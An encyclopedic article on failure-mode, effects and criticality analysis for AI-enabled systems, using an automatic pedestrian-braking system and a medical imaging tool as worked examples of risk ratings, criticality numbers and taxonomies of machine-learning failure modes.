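# Failure-mode and criticality analysis and run-time monitoring of AI-enabled systems

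## AI-enabled systems, component failures and risk

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a safety engineering method in which analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail and work out how each failure affects the whole system. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) also ranks those failures by severity and probability. In run-time monitoring, a monitor checks a system's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions during operation and raises an alarm when they look unsafe. Engineers now apply both failure analysis and run-time monitoring to AI-enabled systems, which combine hardware, software and people and include at least one component produced by machine learning. The behaviour of a learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

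The US military developed failure-mode and criticality analysis in the 1940s to improve the reliability of munitions and published it in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629. NASA issued its own version in 1966 for the Apollo programme, and Ford brought the method into car making in the 1970s.

### Systems, faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), an attempt at a common vocabulary, defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. A system consists of components, which are themselves systems with their own components, down to the level where internal structure no longer matters to the analyst. In a car, for example, the emergency braking system is a component, and the camera is a component of that system. The analyst also decides where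 the system's boundary lies, and therefore whether the driver is a component that may fail or part of the environment.

A component's function is what its designers intend it to do, and a failure is the event in which its service departs from that function. An error is the wrong internal state that leads to the failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Faults can stay dormant for years. For example, a mistake in the code that handles leap days is a fault as soon as the programmer types it. It becomes active on 29 February, when it puts a wrong date into memory, and it leads to a failure only if that date reaches somebody who relies on it. Because components nest, one component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, and a well-designed system may tolerate that fault. Avižienis and colleagues count service as failed if it violates the written specification or if it meets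 a specification that described the function badly.

A failure mode is a way in which a component departs from its function. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, report a person who is not there, put a person in the wrong place, or give the right answer too late. The effects of a failure mode are its consequences, first for the component's output and eventually for the whole system and the people near it. Severity measures how bad the final effect is. A late answer does no harm on an empty road but may kill someone at a crossing, so severity is assigned to an effect in a stated situation rather than to the component.

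Engineers measure how often a system fails either per demand or per hour. A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to prevent harm. The probability of failure per demand suits a system that waits for demands, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, while the failure rate per hour suits a system that works all the time, such as an airliner's flight controls. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft revision of the general safety standard IEC 61508, defines low-demand, high-demand and continuous operation separately. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives typical requirements for both measures. Some reactor protection systems must fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and catastrophic failures of computerised flight controls must be limited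 to about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers usually use the second figure to interpret a rule that no such failure should be expected during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. This interpretation is reasonable because a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours, and the expected number of catastrophic failures in that time is 0.075 at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

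Converting a probability of failure per demand into a failure rate over time requires knowing how often demands arise. A protection system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and faces one demand a year will fail to prevent an accident about once in 10,000 years. With one demand a day, the interval shrinks to about 27 years.

Risk brings probability and severity together. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and the simplest combination is a product, which the analyst adds up over all failure modes:

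risk = Σ (probability of failure mode × severity of its effect)

Suppose one failure mode occurs on 1 demand in 1,000 and does 1 unit of harm, while another occurs on 1 demand in 100,000 and does 100 units. Each contributes an average of 0.001 units of harm per demand, so by this measure neither has priority for repair. Many people would still start with the rarer, more harmful one. That preference is compatible with ISO's word "combination", but not with ranking risks by the product of probability and severity.

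### An illustrative braking system

An automatic emergency braking system, for example, stops a car when a pedestrian is in its path, an event called a demand. The numbers in this example are fictitious.

| Component | Failure on a demand | Probability per demand | Failures in 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector (learned) | Misses the pedestrian | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Radar | Misses the pedestrian | 0.05 | 5,000 |
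| Decision software | Gives no command to brake | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Brakes | Do not slow the car | 0.00001 | 1 |

The system fails if the camera detector and the radar both miss the pedestrian, if the decision software fails, or if the brakes fail. The radar has the worst figure in the table, but its misses cause no harm as long as the camera detector finds the same pedestrian. Brake failures are 5,000 times rarer than radar misses, but the brakes have no backup.

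The example leaves out false braking, in which the car brakes hard when nobody is in its way and the car behind may run into it. Because false braking happens without a demand, an analyst would express its frequency as a rate per hour or per kilometre, not as a probability per demand.

### Random and systematic failure

The four probabilities in the table describe more than one sort of event. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO definition, describes a random failure as one that nobody can predict with certainty, although its rate or probability per demand may be predictable. Degrading hardware, such as worn brakes, is the usual example, and the entry also lists human slips from tiredness or stress. A systematic failure, by contrast, occurs with probability 1 whenever certain conditions hold. Software does not wear out, and a program that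 fails on a given input in a given state will fail again under the same conditions until somebody removes the fault.

Newcomers often conclude that probabilities don't apply to software, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that they do, because "systematic" describes only the mechanism by which a fault causes a failure. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive, or which untried inputs would trigger a fault (engineers who knew would repair it), so the sequence of failures that users see over time is uncertain.

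Their argument carries over to learned components. A trained detector with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall, it will miss that pedestrian on every exact repetition. The chance lies in the street. Write w(x) for the probability that the next demand presents input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector misses on x and 0 if it does not. Then the probability of a miss on the next demand is

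p = Σ w(x) · f(x)

and only w involves chance.

p can change even when the detector does not. A detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 by night. If a tenth of the demands come at night, p is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059. If half of them do, p is 0.0255, more than four times as high. A failure probability for software or a learned component therefore depends on both the component and where it operates, and is incomplete unless both are stated. Littlewood and Strigini add that extrapolation is especially risky for digital systems, because failure-free operation in one context is usually little evidence of reliability in a similar one.

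### When nothing is broken

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a grey coat without having anything that a mechanic or a programmer would call a defect. For a long time, car safety standards gave little guidance on such failures. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain without such faults. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which it divides into two kinds.

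An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers specified. For example, if they never listed an unusual road sign, the car cannot handle it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either one does harm only when a triggering condition activates it. ISO gives the example of a system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and makes an emergency stop on a motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the confusion, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. ISO also separates single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. In the illustrative system, the camera detector's misses are multiple-point insufficiencies, because they lead to hazardous behaviour only if the radar also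 misses.

One could call all of this systematic failure, as ISO concedes, but ISO has a separate standard because the remedies differ. If a specification omits a road sign, for example, a code review will not find the omission in a program that meets the specification.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that of road workers' clothing, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow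 down under any lighting.

IIHS could not explain the result and reports no malfunction in either car. This is consistent with a functional insufficiency, but without a known cause, nobody can say whether it lay in the sensors or in the software that processes their data. More light also did not always improve performance. With the dummy in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95 percent under 10 lux of street lighting but by only 62 percent under 20 lux. An engineer could not safely have inferred performance at one light level from tests at a darker and a brighter one.

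Three models and one dummy are a small sample, and the technology is changing. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item on tests by the American motoring federation AAA, reports that night-time avoidance of pedestrians rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. But in the same tests, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes on the road by 27 percent overall but have a negligible effect in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

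### What changes when a component is learned

Conventional components have a written specification of what they must do, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and sensor reading, so this specification always has gaps. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves smoothly between examples, so that an input between two known ones gets an answer between theirs. The Honda's results under white clothing, whatever their cause, illustrate how strong this assumption is.

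The error rates are also high by the standards of safety engineering. Finding 3-1 of the National Academies attributes "significant error rates" to incomplete sensing, as when a parked van hides a child, and to the statistical nature of learned components, but it gives no figure. Littlewood and Strigini cite estimates from operation of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ potentially safety-related failures per hour for some conventional control and monitoring systems. Failures per hour cannot be compared directly with misses per pedestrian, but the fictitious camera detector's failure rate of 0.01 per demand is a hundred times worse than the 10⁻⁴ that some reactor protection systems must reach.

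An average of 0.01 also does not show where the errors fall. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and a rare condition contributes little to that average. If pedestrians in dark clothing at night make up 1 percent of the examples, a detector can miss every one of them and still score 99 percent. This is the main criticism in Finding 3-8 of the National Academies, which states that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The finding calls for components whose verified accuracy holds across the full range of conditions in which they operate. One approach the report describes is to divide that range into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do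 more harm.

Engineers call that range the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. ISO includes place, time and environment, as well as conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. An ODD might be "motorways, by day, in good weather". The ODD limits what the designers promise, but the car still has to detect when it has left the domain, and a camera that checks for fog makes errors too. The car can also encounter unfamiliar inputs within its ODD, such as a new kind of vehicle on a sunny motorway, and the detectors that should flag them are imperfect.

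Designers therefore choose how accurate a learned component must be. The National Academies describe this as weighing the cost of collecting more data against the component's error rate and the cost of dealing with its errors elsewhere in the design. In the braking system, the radar deals with these errors, so how often a missed pedestrian leads to an accident depends on how often the radar misses the same pedestrian.

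## How a failure-mode and criticality analysis is done

Analysts record a failure-mode and criticality analysis on a worksheet with one row for each failure mode, such as the camera detector missing a pedestrian. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A, describes the procedure step by step. The department cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but military and space engineers still use it. Analysts draw the system's boundary, list the components and their functions, and ask how each function can fail. They then trace the effects of each failure, record its causes and the existing controls, and rate and rank it. Finally, engineers change the design, and the analysts rate the changed parts again.

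### Boundary and functions

In the braking example, the analysts leave the driver outside the boundary, so they can't assume in the worksheet that the driver will brake when the system fails. If they included the driver, they would need rows for the driver's failures, such as looking away from the road.

The analysts also decide how finely to divide the system. A finer division adds rows and work, and the Department of Defense generally advises against going below the level needed to identify the critical items. For ordinary hardware, analysts often start from the parts list and work upwards. That approach does not help with a neural network, which may have millions of numerical parameters, because engineers usually cannot say what any one parameter is for and so cannot list the ways it might fail.

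For items like this, MIL-STD-1629A has a functional approach, in which analysts list the outputs an item should produce and ask how each can go wrong. The camera detector's function might be to report the position of every pedestrian in the car's path, to within half a metre and within a tenth of a second. The statement needs these limits because, without them, two analysts could disagree about whether a detection that is 70 centimetres off is a failure.

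### Failure modes and effects

Guide words help analysts find failure modes that they would not otherwise have thought of. In one set, applied to the detector, "none" means missing everybody, "too much" means reporting a person who is not there, "too little" means reporting only one person out of three, "wrong" means giving a wrong position, and "late" means answering too late. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so if a correct answer comes half a second late, the car has about 7 metres less in which to brake.

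The Department of Defense has a similar minimum list, which includes intermittent operation and failure to stop at the right time. Both are useful here, because a detection may come and go from one image to the next, and the car may keep braking after the pedestrian has reached the pavement. Researchers have also drawn up lists specific to machine learning.

Analysts trace the effects of each failure mode at three levels. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the local effect is an output with no pedestrian in it. At the next level, the decision software has only the radar to rely on. The end effect is on the car and the people near it. These three rows, with the intermediate level left out, show the result for the braking system:

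| Component and function | Failure mode | Possible causes | Local effect | End effect | Existing controls | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector: finds pedestrians | Misses the pedestrian | Dark clothing at night; few such training examples | No pedestrian in the output | Car does not brake if the radar misses the same pedestrian | Radar | I |
| Decision software: commands braking | Gives no command | Programming fault; situation missing from the specification | Brakes receive no command | Car does not brake | Code review and testing | I |
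| Brakes: slow the car | Do not slow the car | Leaking brake line; worn parts | Little or no braking force | Car hits the pedestrian | Inspection; warning light | I |

The severity column uses the four categories of MIL-STD-1629A. Category I, catastrophic, covers failures that may cause death or the loss of a whole weapon system. Category II covers severe injury or major damage, Category III covers minor injury or damage, and Category IV covers failures that lead only to unscheduled repairs. Analysts rate each failure by its worst potential consequence, so all three rows are Category I.

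The standard's basic rule is to treat each failure as the only one in the system, but when a failure gives no sign that it has happened, the Department of Defense tells analysts to also consider what a second failure would do. This applies when the camera detector misses a pedestrian, because its output is the same as on an empty road. The detector's row therefore has to mention the radar, since a missed pedestrian would look harmless if analysts assumed the radar was working. Analysts need other methods, such as fault trees, for larger combinations of failures.

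### The criticality number

The criticality analysis adds a number to each row. In MIL-STD-1629A, the criticality number of a failure mode is

C = β · α · λ · t

- λ is the part's failure rate, usually per hour, with all its failure modes taken together.
- α is the failure-mode ratio, the share of those failures that take the form in question. For a complete list of failure modes, the ratios of one part add up to 1.
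- β is the probability that the failure mode, once it has occurred, leads to the loss named in its severity category.
- t is the operating time in hours, or the number of operating cycles.

Suppose a valve fails twice in a million hours (λ = 0.000002 per hour), 30 percent of its failures leave it stuck shut (α = 0.3), and half of those cause a loss in Category II (β = 0.5). Over 1,000 hours,

C = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.0003

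If 10,000 such valves each ran for 1,000 hours, the analyst would expect three losses. The valve's criticality number for a severity category is the sum of the numbers for all its failure modes in that category.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate and small values of λ, according to *Criticality Analysis* in the online reliability reference ReliaWiki. Parts that wear out violate the first assumption because their failure rate rises with age.

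The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. Analysts usually take λ from a handbook and adjust it for the conditions of use. In the standard's worked example, a base rate of 0.1 failures per million hours becomes 7.2 when multiplied by 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality. β is the analyst's judgement. The standard allows any value between 0.1 and 1 for a "probable loss", so one analyst may choose 0.15 and another 0.9, and their criticality numbers will differ by a factor of six. The Department of Defense therefore recommends using the numbers only to indicate relative priority.

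### Inputs that a learned component lacks

No handbook gives a failure rate for a pedestrian detector, and MIL-STD-1629A excludes software from its scope altogether. Hours of operation are also a poor measure, because a detector's misses depend on the demands it meets. The product α · λ · t is the expected number of failures of one kind, and analysts can get the same quantity from the probability p of the failure mode per demand and the number of demands n:

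C = β · p · n

For the camera detector, p is 0.01, and β is the probability that the radar misses a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. If the two miss pedestrians independently, β is 0.05, and over 1,000 demands C is 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.5. The decision software and the brakes have no backup, so β is 1, and their values of C are 0.1 and 0.01. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both sensors may miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. If the radar missed half of the pedestrians that the detector missed, C would be 5 instead of 0.5.

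Failure-mode ratios are missing too, but engineers can estimate them by sorting the errors a detector makes on labelled test data by type. If a test on 10,000 recorded crossings produces 100 misses, 20 wrong positions and 5 late answers, the ratios are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. Like p, they hold only for one version of the detector and one mix of crossings, whereas a handbook entry for a valve can apply, with adjustments, to every valve of the same type.

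If there is no test data early in a project, MIL-STD-1629A lets analysts estimate the ratios from what the item is supposed to do, or use one of five probability levels instead of the criticality number.

### The criticality matrix

A criticality number is the expected number of losses within one severity category, and it doesn't account for how much worse a death is than a minor injury. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report*, a help page for analysis software, points out that engineers therefore can't use these numbers to rank failures from different categories in one list.

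The criticality matrix plots severity and probability on separate axes. Severity increases from left to right, from Category IV to Category I, and probability increases from bottom to top. Analysts write each failure mode's identification number in the matching cell. A failure mode in the top right corner is both severe and frequent and needs attention first, while one in the bottom left corner can wait.

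The three braking failures are all in the Category I column, with the camera detector's misses at the top and brake failures at the bottom. Failures in different columns are harder to order. A Category II failure may be more frequent than a Category I failure, which puts it higher up but further left. Under the standard, analysts judge such cases by how far along the diagonal each failure lies. This is only a rough guide, so somebody still has to decide how many severe injuries to accept to avoid one death.

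The vertical axis can show either the criticality number or the five probability levels, which run from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). The Department of Defense defines the levels as shares of the item's overall probability of failure during its operating time. A failure mode is at level A if its share is above 0.20 and at level E if its share is below 0.001. Read literally, this definition can mislead, because a leak that accounts for a quarter of all brake failures would be at level A along with the camera detector's misses, even though the misses are 4,000 times as frequent. To compare components, an analyst needs to plot absolute probabilities.

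### The risk priority number

The car industry long ranked failure modes with a simpler score, the risk priority number (RPN). A team gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means the existing controls are unlikely to catch the failure. The product of the ratings runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams usually start with the highest-scoring failures.

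Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can put the wrong failure first. A catastrophic failure mode with ratings of 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a moderate one with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, describes two manufacturing defects that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. Inspectors catch almost all of these defects, but those that escape can kill a customer. The second has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10. It regularly reaches customers but only annoys them.

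Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they only give an order. It treats a rating of 8 as twice as bad as a rating of 4, when 8 is worse but not necessarily twice as bad. SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* shows the distortion because it ties occurrence ratings to failure rates. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 stand for rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while 4, 5 and 6 all stand for 10⁻³. Moving from 1 to 3 therefore only triples the RPN, although the failure rate increases a hundredfold. Moving from 4 to 6 raises the RPN by half, although the rate stays the same.

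Practitioners knew about these problems. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, suggested in its manual (AIAG, 2008) that teams should not use the RPN as their primary measure of risk. According to Quality Digest, earlier practice also required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A team that followed this rule would not have overlooked the catastrophic failure with an RPN of 40. But the rule does not cover a failure with a severity of 8, which has an RPN of only 32 if its other two ratings are both 2.

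In 2019 the American group AIAG and the German car industry association VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN. The handbook has new rating tables, a supplement on monitoring and a method called action priority (AIAG, 2019). Instead of multiplying the ratings, a team looks up their combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Quality Digest reports that severity has the most weight in the table, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International (2021) added action priority to its own FMEA standard, J1739, which draws on the handbook.

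A table avoids the false arithmetic because its makers can consider each combination of ratings separately, without assuming that an 8 is twice a 4. It is also coarser, with only three priorities for 1,000 possible combinations, so many failure modes will share a priority and the team has to order them by some other means. The ratings are still human judgements, as they were for the RPN.

### Rating a medical imaging tool

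*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies the older score to a machine-learning tool in a generic hospital imaging process. A scanner produces an image, the tool marks possible tumours or outlines organs, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment.

They took their scales from a report on radiation therapy by Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The occurrence scale runs from 1, for failures in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, to 10, for failures in more than 5 percent. The detection scale runs from 1, for a probability below 0.0001 that a failure goes unnoticed, to 10, for a probability above 0.2. The severity scale is described only in words, from "no effect" to "catastrophic".

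The tool's main failure mode is a wrong prediction, and Mercolli and colleagues gave each cause its own row:

| Cause of the wrong prediction | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Input is unsuitable for the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The rating of 10 for detection is based on the cautious assumption that the hospital knows nothing about the model's robustness. Good test results would not have shown that the model was robust. The researchers trained a network to outline livers, using scans of 131 patients, and it performed well on test images. But when they altered an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, the outline became clearly worse. They still kept the occurrence rating at 3 because they did not expect carefully constructed disturbances in normal hospital work.

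Numerical anchors give a team something to measure, and the camera detector's 1 percent miss rate would fall within the occurrence scale. But the top rating on each scale covers a wide range of probabilities, and differences within that range matter for learned components. A detector that misses 6 percent of pedestrians and one that misses 40 percent would both get a 10 for occurrence. A monitor that catches three quarters of a model's errors would get a 10 for detection, the same as no monitor at all, because an error still has a 0.25 probability of going unnoticed. An analyst who has measured these probabilities loses information by converting them into ratings.

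### Disagreement between raters

Mercolli and colleagues warn that the ratings are often subjective and can vary widely, but they did not measure this variation by having a second team rate the same process. They advise against reusing their values in a real analysis and question whether multiplying the three ratings makes sense.

Small disagreements over ratings could change the RPN considerably. If another team lowered each rating for the non-robust model by one point, its RPN would fall from 240 to 126, just above the next-highest scores in the paper's analysis, which are 120. If the team instead raised occurrence and severity by one point each, the RPN would be 360.

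Ratings can also conflict within one worksheet. Mercolli and colleagues rate the occurrence of wrong predictions at 3 or lower, depending on the cause, but they rate faulty output from the tool at 6 when it is listed as a cause of a physician's misinterpretation. Faulty output can't mislead physicians more often than it occurs. The higher rating may include faulty data transfer, which they list separately with an occurrence of up to 4, but they do not explain the difference.

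The Task Group 100 report strongly advises that a team from several professions agree on the ratings. Discussion can correct individual mistakes, but it also hides how much the members first disagreed. If they record their ratings separately before the discussion, the hospital can see which rows depend most on who rated them.

### Acting and rating again

A ranked worksheet is useful only if it leads to design changes. According to the Department of Defense, probably the greatest criticism of FMECA was that it had done little to improve designs, mainly because analysts worked in isolation and finished too late. The department considers a rough analysis finished in time more valuable than a detailed one finished after changes have become expensive.

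The joint car-industry handbook has a separate step in which the team identifies the actions needed, assigns responsibilities and deadlines, and documents what people did and whether it worked (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). An AIAG correction sheet (2020) states that if nobody takes action, neither the risk nor the action priority changes.

The new ratings should reflect what the action changed. In the medical example, a physician reviews every result before treatment, so a wrong prediction harms the patient only if the physician also fails to notice it. Mercolli and colleagues would therefore lower the detection rating in a second round. The model has not improved, and the lower rating is justified only if physicians do notice its errors, which the hospital would have to check. The authors consider a single such barrier insufficient for some risks and suggest regularly testing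 the model in-house with corrupted and deliberately difficult images.

The Department of Defense requires analysts to repeat the analysis for the redesigned part of a system. That part is easy to identify when a mechanic fits a stronger brake line. But when engineers retrain the camera detector with more night scenes, they change its parameters throughout, and it may start to miss pedestrians it used to detect in daylight. All of the detector's rows in the worksheet then need new tests and ratings, including those for failures that the retraining was not meant to affect.

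## How learned components fail

When engineers retrain the camera detector with more night scenes, annotators may overlook some pedestrians in the new images, which is a failure of the process that produces the model. If the detector then misses a pedestrian on a dark road, that is a failure of the model in operation. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) pointed out that one published taxonomy combined these two kinds of failure. Pai suggested that the process failures were potential causes of the model failures.

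On a worksheet, a missed pedestrian belongs in the failure-mode column and an overlooked label in the cause column. An analyst who lists both as separate failure modes may count the same accidents twice.

### What the output can get wrong

A pedestrian detector in operation can fail in at least seven ways:

| Failure mode | What the detector reports | Possible effect in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
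| Missed object | Nothing, although a pedestrian is there | Only the radar can trigger braking |
| False object | A pedestrian who is not there | Car brakes for no reason |
| Wrong class | A post instead of a pedestrian | Decision software expects no movement |
| Wrong position | A pedestrian on the pavement who is in the road | Car brakes late or not at all |
| Flicker | A pedestrian in some images but not in others | Braking starts late or keeps stopping |
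| Late output | The right answer, too late | Car has less distance in which to brake |
| Confident error | A wrong answer with a high confidence score | Decision software has no reason to doubt the answer |

The last row applies mainly to false objects, wrong classes and wrong positions. A missed pedestrian usually has no score, because most detectors discard candidates that score below a threshold.

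How engineers score a test partly determines which failure mode they record. Test software usually pairs each reported object with a real one nearby. Suppose it accepts pairs up to 1 metre apart, and the detector places a pedestrian 1.2 metres from her true position. The software then counts one missed object and one false detection. With a limit of 1.5 metres, it would count one position error instead. Changing the limit can therefore change the failure-mode ratios on the worksheet even if the detector stays the same.

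Flicker does not show up if engineers score each image separately. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the decision software brakes only after three detections in a row, to avoid braking for false objects. Detector A repeatedly finds the pedestrian in two images and misses her in the third. Detector B misses her in the first three images and finds her in the next six. Both detectors find her in six of the nine images, but B triggers the brakes after about 0.6 seconds and A never does. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) presents an error model for driving systems that describes errors as sequences over time and classifies them by pattern.

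### One error in three schemes

Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian at the kerb and puts her in the right place, but classes her as a static object. The decision software assumes the object will stay where it is, so it does not slow the car. This does no harm if she waits, but if she steps into the road, the car starts braking later than it would have if the detector had classed her correctly. Three published schemes for analysing such errors bring out different aspects of this one.

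Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced a classification FMEA in 2019. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a tool that identifies failure modes and risk levels in perception models. In a classifier, the failure modes are confusions of one class with another. A detector with four classes (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and static object) has 4 × 3 = 12 possible confusions. Counting "nothing there" as a fifth class adds missed objects and false detections, for a total of 20.

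An analyst can then rate each type of confusion separately. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the decision software still predicts movement, and the car slows down. If it mistakes a post for a pedestrian, the car brakes needlessly. Mistaking a pedestrian for a post is more dangerous than either, but a single accuracy figure does not show this. Suppose a detector mistakes 60 of 10,000 pedestrians for cyclists and 30 for static objects. If retraining swaps the two numbers, accuracy stays the same but the number of dangerous errors doubles.

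Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the hazard. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a learned component's output can put the whole system into a dangerous state, even if the output is correct. They call performance "expected" if it matches what developers saw when they validated the model, and "unexpected" if developers neither anticipated nor observed it. Combining this with whether the output is accurate gives four modes:

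| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping function correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that is no longer valid |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
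| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

The two accurate modes are the main addition, because an ordinary FMEA has no row for a component that meets its requirement. Smith and colleagues also separate the requirement on a component from the safety threshold, beyond which its error endangers somebody. For example, the braking system's detector must report positions to within half a metre. If a pedestrian stands 0.3 metres inside the edge of the car's path and the detector places her 0.4 metres too far out, it meets the requirement but puts her outside the path, so the car does not brake.

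The pedestrian classed as a post is a case "with error". It contributes to a hazard only if she steps out when the car can no longer stop in time. The error is expected if the validation tests included such confusions, and unexpected otherwise. Smith and colleagues mostly recommend preventing expected modes, for example with better training data, and rely more on run-time detection and recovery for unexpected ones. Once a test engineer has recorded the confusion, the error is arguably no longer unexpected, even though the detector and the street have not changed. Smith and colleagues present their modes as a guide to thinking about hazards, to be used alongside FMEA, and do not claim that the list is complete.

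Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, build on the joint AIAG and VDA handbook, which lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. They add an eighth, early function, and relate the list to whether an output is continuous, such as a distance in metres, or categorical, such as a class. A reported distance can exceed the true one, but the class "post" cannot exceed "pedestrian", so for categorical outputs they leave out degraded and exceeding function and record a wrong value as partial function.

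Campean and colleagues tried the taxonomy on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers had complained that the system missed signs and that it braked harshly after reading a limit as too low. The analysis covers two outputs, the speed limit (categorical) and the distance to where it begins (continuous), as well as the processing time, which must be shorter than the interval between images. Because each output has its own failure modes, the analysis can describe a case where the limit is right but the distance is too long. Campean and colleagues treat failures of the two outputs as independent, but note that analysts must account for any correlation. Some correlation seems likely, since a blurred image could affect both.

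In this scheme, locating a pedestrian correctly but misclassifying her counts as a partial function. If the class alternates between "post" and "pedestrian" from one image to the next, the function is intermittent, and if the correct class arrives after two seconds, the function is delayed. The taxonomy covers timing, but "partial function" applies whether the component mistakes the pedestrian for a post or a cyclist, so an analyst would still want a list of the classes it confuses.

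Campean and colleagues think their categories worked well, and describe the case study as preliminary validation. They carried out the case study themselves, as a paper analysis of a proposed feature. They also expect the taxonomy to make worksheets more consistent, but testing that would require several teams to analyse the same system separately.

### Parts without functions

Critics of these methods can object that FMEA was designed for things made of parts with separate functions, and that a neural network's parameters have no separate functions an analyst could list. Smith and colleagues cite Salay and Czarnecki, who argued that learned components are hard to assure partly because people often cannot interpret their internal logic and partly because their tasks are often hard or impossible to specify. Engineers might not need machine learning for a task they could fully specify.

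The usual reply is to follow the functional approach of MIL-STD-1629A and define failure modes at the interface where the detector passes its results to the decision software. Campean and colleagues treat the sign reader as a black box in this way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) also concentrates on the interface between perception and planning. A strange value inside the network can cause harm only if it changes an output, so a complete list of output failures would include its effects.

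This answers the objection about internal parts but not the one about specification. The requirement "Report every pedestrian" doesn't specify whether a police officer on a horse counts, and an analyst cannot call the output in that case wrong until somebody decides. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

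Listing failures at the interface also gives the analyst less help in finding their causes. An engineer can take apart a stuck valve and find a worn seal, but has to look for the cause of a detector's failure in the training data, the training process and the conditions on the road.

### Causes of a wrong answer

The simplest cause is a gap in the training data. If engineers collected images only from April to September, the detector has not been trained on people in heavy winter coats, and its output for them depends on how it generalizes from other people. Smith and colleagues recommend that developers include conditions known to precede hazards, such as sensor malfunctions, in the training data. They caution that training may fail to converge when the data are more varied.

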